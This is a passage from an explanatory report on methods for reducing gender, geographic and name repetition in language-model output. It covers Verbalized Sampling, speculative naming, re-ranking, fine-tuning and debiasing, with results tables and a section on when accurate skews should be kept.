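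This works only if the model follows the prompt, but models almost always did so when Mickel and colleagues specified a gender.

Drawing by lot corrects who appears, but not how the text describes them. The biographies that Mickel and colleagues requested with a stated gender still used different words for women and men, so a set with equal numbers of each could still contain the same stereotypes. Similarly, a program can set half of a model's stories in sub-Saharan Africa, but those stories may still name fewer local places and contain more hardship than the model's stories about North America.

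Someone also has to write the list and decide when to use it. Choosing settings at random from a list of the world's cities, weighted by population, would place few stories in Honduras and none in villages. A program that added a random gender to a request for a medieval pope's biography would produce nonsense whenever it chose "female".

Adding random words to a prompt is a weaker method because nothing fixes how the model uses them. It didn't stop "Marcus" from being the most common male name in Benji Smith's experiment. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists a related technique, String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings as a source of variation. A random string can reliably determine a choice if a rule connects the two, such as "write about a woman if the last digit is even", but the method is then equivalent to drawing lots.

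### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who argued that human raters' preference for typical text makes models' answers less varied, also proposed a remedy that needs no retraining. In Verbalized Sampling, the user prompts the model for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each. The user can also request only unusual answers, such as those with a probability below 10%.

Suppose a model answers the request "Name a city" with Lisbon 90% of the time and Kyoto 10%. Asked for five cities with probabilities, it might list Lisbon (0.30), Kyoto (0.25), Lagos (0.20), Lima (0.15) and Hanoi (0.10). A program could then draw one city according to those probabilities. Lisbon's share would fall to 30%, and the entropy would rise from 0.47 bits to 2.23, equivalent to about 4.7 equally common cities. However, if the model listed the same five cities every time, no other city would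 appear.

The method asks a model for a distribution of answers instead of a single answer. The most typical answer to a request for one city is a famous city, but the most typical answer to a request for a distribution may resemble the distribution the model learned before post-training. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for the 50 US states, the averages over ten attempts were close to each state's relative frequency in a large collection of web text.

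Verbalized Sampling therefore remedies narrowing but not skew in the training text. A model that mentioned countries in the same proportions as OLMo 2's training text would still name France about three times as often as Brazil.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". For each question, they collected 100 answers with each type of request and measured the share of correct answers that appeared at least once. The figures below are averages over eight models.

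| Request | Correct answers that appeared |
|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 10% |
| "Another one" within the same conversation | 51% |
| A plain list | 64% |
| A list with probabilities | 67% |
| Several rounds of lists with probabilities | 71% |

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list instead of one answer at a time. Part of that improvement is due to the way the two methods were compared, because a list of 20 different states always covers 40% of them, while 100 separate requests can all return California. Accuracy was slightly lower with lists, where about 96% of the answers were correct, compared with almost 100% of the single ones.

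Simulated dice rolls gave a similar result. The researchers measured how far the rolls were from equal shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. A plain list reduced the divergence by about 94%, and a list with probabilities reduced it by about 97%.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage in asking for probabilities. With a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the correct ones when the prompt asked for all of them, and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8B version of Llama covered 92% and 89%. Someone who wants more varied names or cities can therefore start by asking for a plain list.

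The probabilities seem to matter more for stories. People rated how much the two stories in a pair differed on a scale from 1 to 4, and the averages were 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for Verbalized Sampling. The next table shows automatic scores, out of 100, for stories by four of the models. The first number in each cell measures how much the stories differ in meaning, and the second is a quality rating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

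| Model | Single story | Plain list | List with probabilities | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.2 / 50.1 | 24.6 / 44.8 | 27.6 / 43.4 | 28.2 / 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 / 59.7 | 27.8 / 54.9 | 29.2 / 54.5 | 30.8 / 58.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 / 62.2 | 26.4 / 59.8 | 32.4 / 58.9 | 32.8 / 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 / 65.8 | 29.6 / 66.2 | 34.6 / 65.9 | 37.0 / 68.0 |

In a single round, the extra variety lowered the quality of three models' stories, most of all GPT-4.1 mini's. Using several rounds recovered nearly all the lost quality for GPT-4.1 and Claude. Gemini's stories didn't get worse under any of the methods.

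The method also shows that much of the variety missing from a model's output after post-training can still be recovered. Zhang and colleagues had the open model Tulu 3 70B continue poems. Its diversity score was 45.4 before post-training. After preference training, the score was 10.8 with single requests and about 30 with Verbalized Sampling.

None of these scores measures gender or geography. In the printed examples, three stories from single requests all begin with the disappearance of a woman called Elara. Three from Verbalized Sampling are about an email from a friend called Mark, the death of the last star, and a DJ called Frankie. The plots vary far more, but the two named characters in the second set are men. Three stories are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why a study of gender would have to count the characters separately.

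### Replacing Elara

A ban on a model's favorite answers can simply create new favorites. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* measured this with 44,782 stories in four languages that 20 models wrote between May and July 2026. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

repetition = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

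Here c is the number of characters with a particular name, and N is the total number of named characters. If four of ten characters are named Elara, two are named Elias and the other four have unique names, the repetition is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 16%.

The researchers split the total into a part from old favorites (names given to at least 2% of a model's characters before any remedy) and a part from all other names. A remedy that works should lower the first part without raising the second.

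Telling the models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect, and repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models. The table compares three stronger remedies. The last column gives the share of names in the English stories that appear in US records of real given names.

| Remedy | Repetition of old favorites | Repetition of other names | Real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
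| Ban on the model's 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Second model that reviews names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban nearly eliminated the names the models had used most, but repetition of other names rose almost fivefold. Gemma 3 27B started calling characters Hemlock, and many other replacements were invented names. The ban was counterproductive for Llama 3.3 70B. This model had rarely named its characters, but after receiving the list of banned names it named 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

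Speculative naming, the researchers' own method, separates the names from the story. The model first writes the story with placeholders for the names. In a second request, it proposes five sets of names, each with a probability, as in Verbalized Sampling. A program then gives every name a score, which is its share of the characters in the model's earlier stories or in the current run, whichever is larger. It chooses among the sets by this rule:

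chance of a set ∝ p × exp(−λs)

Here p is the set's stated probability, s is the sum of its names' scores, and λ determines how heavily the program penalizes common names. Suppose the model gives a set with Elara a probability of 0.6 and another set a probability of 0.4, and the first set scores 0.20 and the second 0.01. With λ at 10, the weights are 0.6 × e^−2 = 0.08 and 0.4 × e^−0.1 = 0.36, so the set with Elara has an 18% chance of being chosen instead of 60%.

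The strict version rejects any set that contains a name with a score of 2% or more, then takes the most probable of the remaining sets. If every set fails, it takes the one with the lowest total score. This version cut repetition by 95% on average. Without any penalty, the method still cut repetition by 89%, so most of the benefit came from the placeholders and the candidate lists. But without a running count, some names remained overused. Elara was still the most common name in Qwen 3.5 9B's stories, at 9% to 12% of characters, until the researchers turned the penalty on.

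The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary story. Three readers, one of them an author of the study, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. Eight comparisons between the strict version and ordinary stories gave a clear result on names, and the readers found the strict version's names more natural in six of them. They found the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten comparisons. Neither result is statistically significant.

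Reducing repetition doesn't necessarily improve gender balance. If twenty other women's names replaced Elara, the repetition score would fall sharply but the share of women would stay the same. The researchers suggest that their method could control anything a program can count, which would include genders and cities. For genders, a 2% cap would reject nearly every possible set, so the program would have to aim for a chosen share instead, which again requires a baseline.

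### Changing a list of experts

Recommendations leave less room for correction because the people named must be real. One option is re-ranking, in which a program requests more names than it needs and selects from them. Suppose a model lists 30 physicists in order of importance, six of them women. To fill a list of ten with at least three women, the program can take the three highest-ranked women and the seven highest-ranked men. Re-ranking can't include anyone the model left out, and it moves some men down the order, which users may not want if they asked for the most cited people.

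Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested changes that ordinary users can make. Asking for a balanced list of 100 physicists increased gender and ethnic diversity, but fewer of the names matched real physicists, and models refused more often. Accuracy fell the most when the request was for women only.

One likely reason is that models recognise female physicists less often than equally prominent men, as Liu, Elekes and colleagues found. A model asked to name 50 or 100 women may therefore run out of real ones sooner and start inventing them.

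Gender parity measures how closely a list matches the field, and a half-female list may match it no better than an all-male one. The balanced lists had about the same parity as the ordinary ones, but this does not show that the request for balance was ineffective. Diversity is the better measure for a user who wants equal numbers.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez also gave two Gemini models access to web search. The share of real names stayed high, but the lists became less diverse in gender and ethnicity. No change they tested improved both accuracy and parity.

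Das and Sakib are more optimistic about both prompts and retrieval, which supplies a model with outside information. They report that each substantially reduced bias in recommendations of books, songs and films. However, their goal was different: they wanted different groups of users to receive similar genres, and a model could do that while still recommending mostly works by American men.

### Changing the model

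Retraining can change a model's defaults for all users, including those who never ask for variety. Only people with access to the model's weights can do it, and they have to repeat it for each new model.

A long-standing approach balances the training text by swapping genders. For every sentence such as "He repaired the engine", a program adds "She repaired the engine", so both pronouns appear equally often with each job. The swap can produce false statements about real people and impossible ones about pregnancy or prostate cancer. Rickman had to exclude some care records for similar reasons. In languages such as Spanish or Polish, the program also has to change adjectives or verbs.

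Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, can aim for a particular distribution. The usual training loss is:

loss = −Σ q(i) ln p(i)

Here q(i) is option i's share of the examples, and p(i) is the probability the model gives it. If half of the examples use "she" and half use "he", a model that gives "he" 90% has a loss of 1.20. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives each pronoun 50%. If 20% of the examples used "she", the loss would be lowest when the model gave "she" 20%, so the same procedure can be used to train a model toward equal shares or toward the shares in the workforce.

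*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning can correct both answers that vary too much and answers that vary too little. Changing the temperature can't do both at once, because it makes all answers more varied or all answers less varied.

Preference training can also reward variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes a method called Diverse Preference Optimization, which considers rarity as well as quality when selecting the answers a model should learn to prefer. Another method trains a model away from overused words and names, and reportedly suppresses about 90% of them while reducing quality by less than 1%. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma trained this way, they found that new favorites had replaced the suppressed names, as also happened with the ban.

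Other researchers train models to vary their answers on request. *PRISM* (2026) does this to help models explore more solutions to a problem, and reports that the method preserved variety during later training on mathematics and coding. *Forty Shades of Blue* adds special tokens to the prompt, each meant to produce a different kind of answer. A user could then keep a consistent style for a report and ask for variety in a set of stories. But a model that varies its solutions to an equation or the plots of its stories can still make every engineer a woman.

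Post-training can change the gender balance, as it did in OLMo 3's stories about workers, but writing about more women doesn't necessarily reduce stereotyping. The models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote mostly about women and still ranked the jobs in a stereotypical order.

A further option is to change the numbers inside a model directly. An early version, from 2016, removed gender from the lists of numbers that represent words. If v is the list for "programmer" and g is a direction of length 1 that separates male words from female ones, the corrected list is:

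v′ = v − (v · g)g

The result has no component along g, so "programmer" is no closer to "he" than to "she" in that direction. Current models represent words differently depending on the context, so a correction has to act while the model is writing. Fuentes and Mueller showed that altering the internal signal for a user's expertise changes a model's behaviour, but they didn't show that a similar intervention could even out the genders in a model's stories without damaging the writing.

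### The case for leaving accurate skews alone

Some differences in who appears in a text match the facts, and removing them makes the text less accurate. The best-known example is Gemini's pictures of Black, Asian and female soldiers of Nazi Germany. Variety would have been reasonable in pictures of soldiers in general, but the request specified an army that had excluded most of the people shown. The same constraint applies to a novel set in a 19th-century parliament and to a list of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb.

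The argument for matching real statistics also applies to the present. If a student reads a hundred generated profiles of engineers and half are women, the student may conclude that engineering has no shortage of women. Equal shares could therefore hide the inequality that their supporters want to end. Matching the statistics also means that a company does not have to decide how society ought to look, which many users would rather not leave to it.

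But the argument is much stronger for history, reference material and simulated data than for fiction, because readers don't take a single invented engineer in a story as evidence about the workforce.

Real-world facts don't justify most of the skews that researchers have found. Generated biographies of people in male-dominated jobs are mostly about women, which doesn't match the workforce. Models also made 95% of gendered animals male, which no statistics could justify, and 11 models named the San Diego Zoo, although no fact about zoos required that choice.

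If a model gave men exactly their real-world 80% share of engineers, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would raise that share to 94%, and post-training could narrow the distribution further. Matching the real world would then require the same tools as producing equal shares, such as a weighted draw or fine-tuning towards a target.

In practice, it is hard to recognise which requests call for accuracy. "A German soldier in 1943" leaves little doubt, but "a German soldier" could mean one from the Second World War or one from today's army, which includes women. A chatbot can ask which the user means, or choose one and state the assumption so that the user can correct it.
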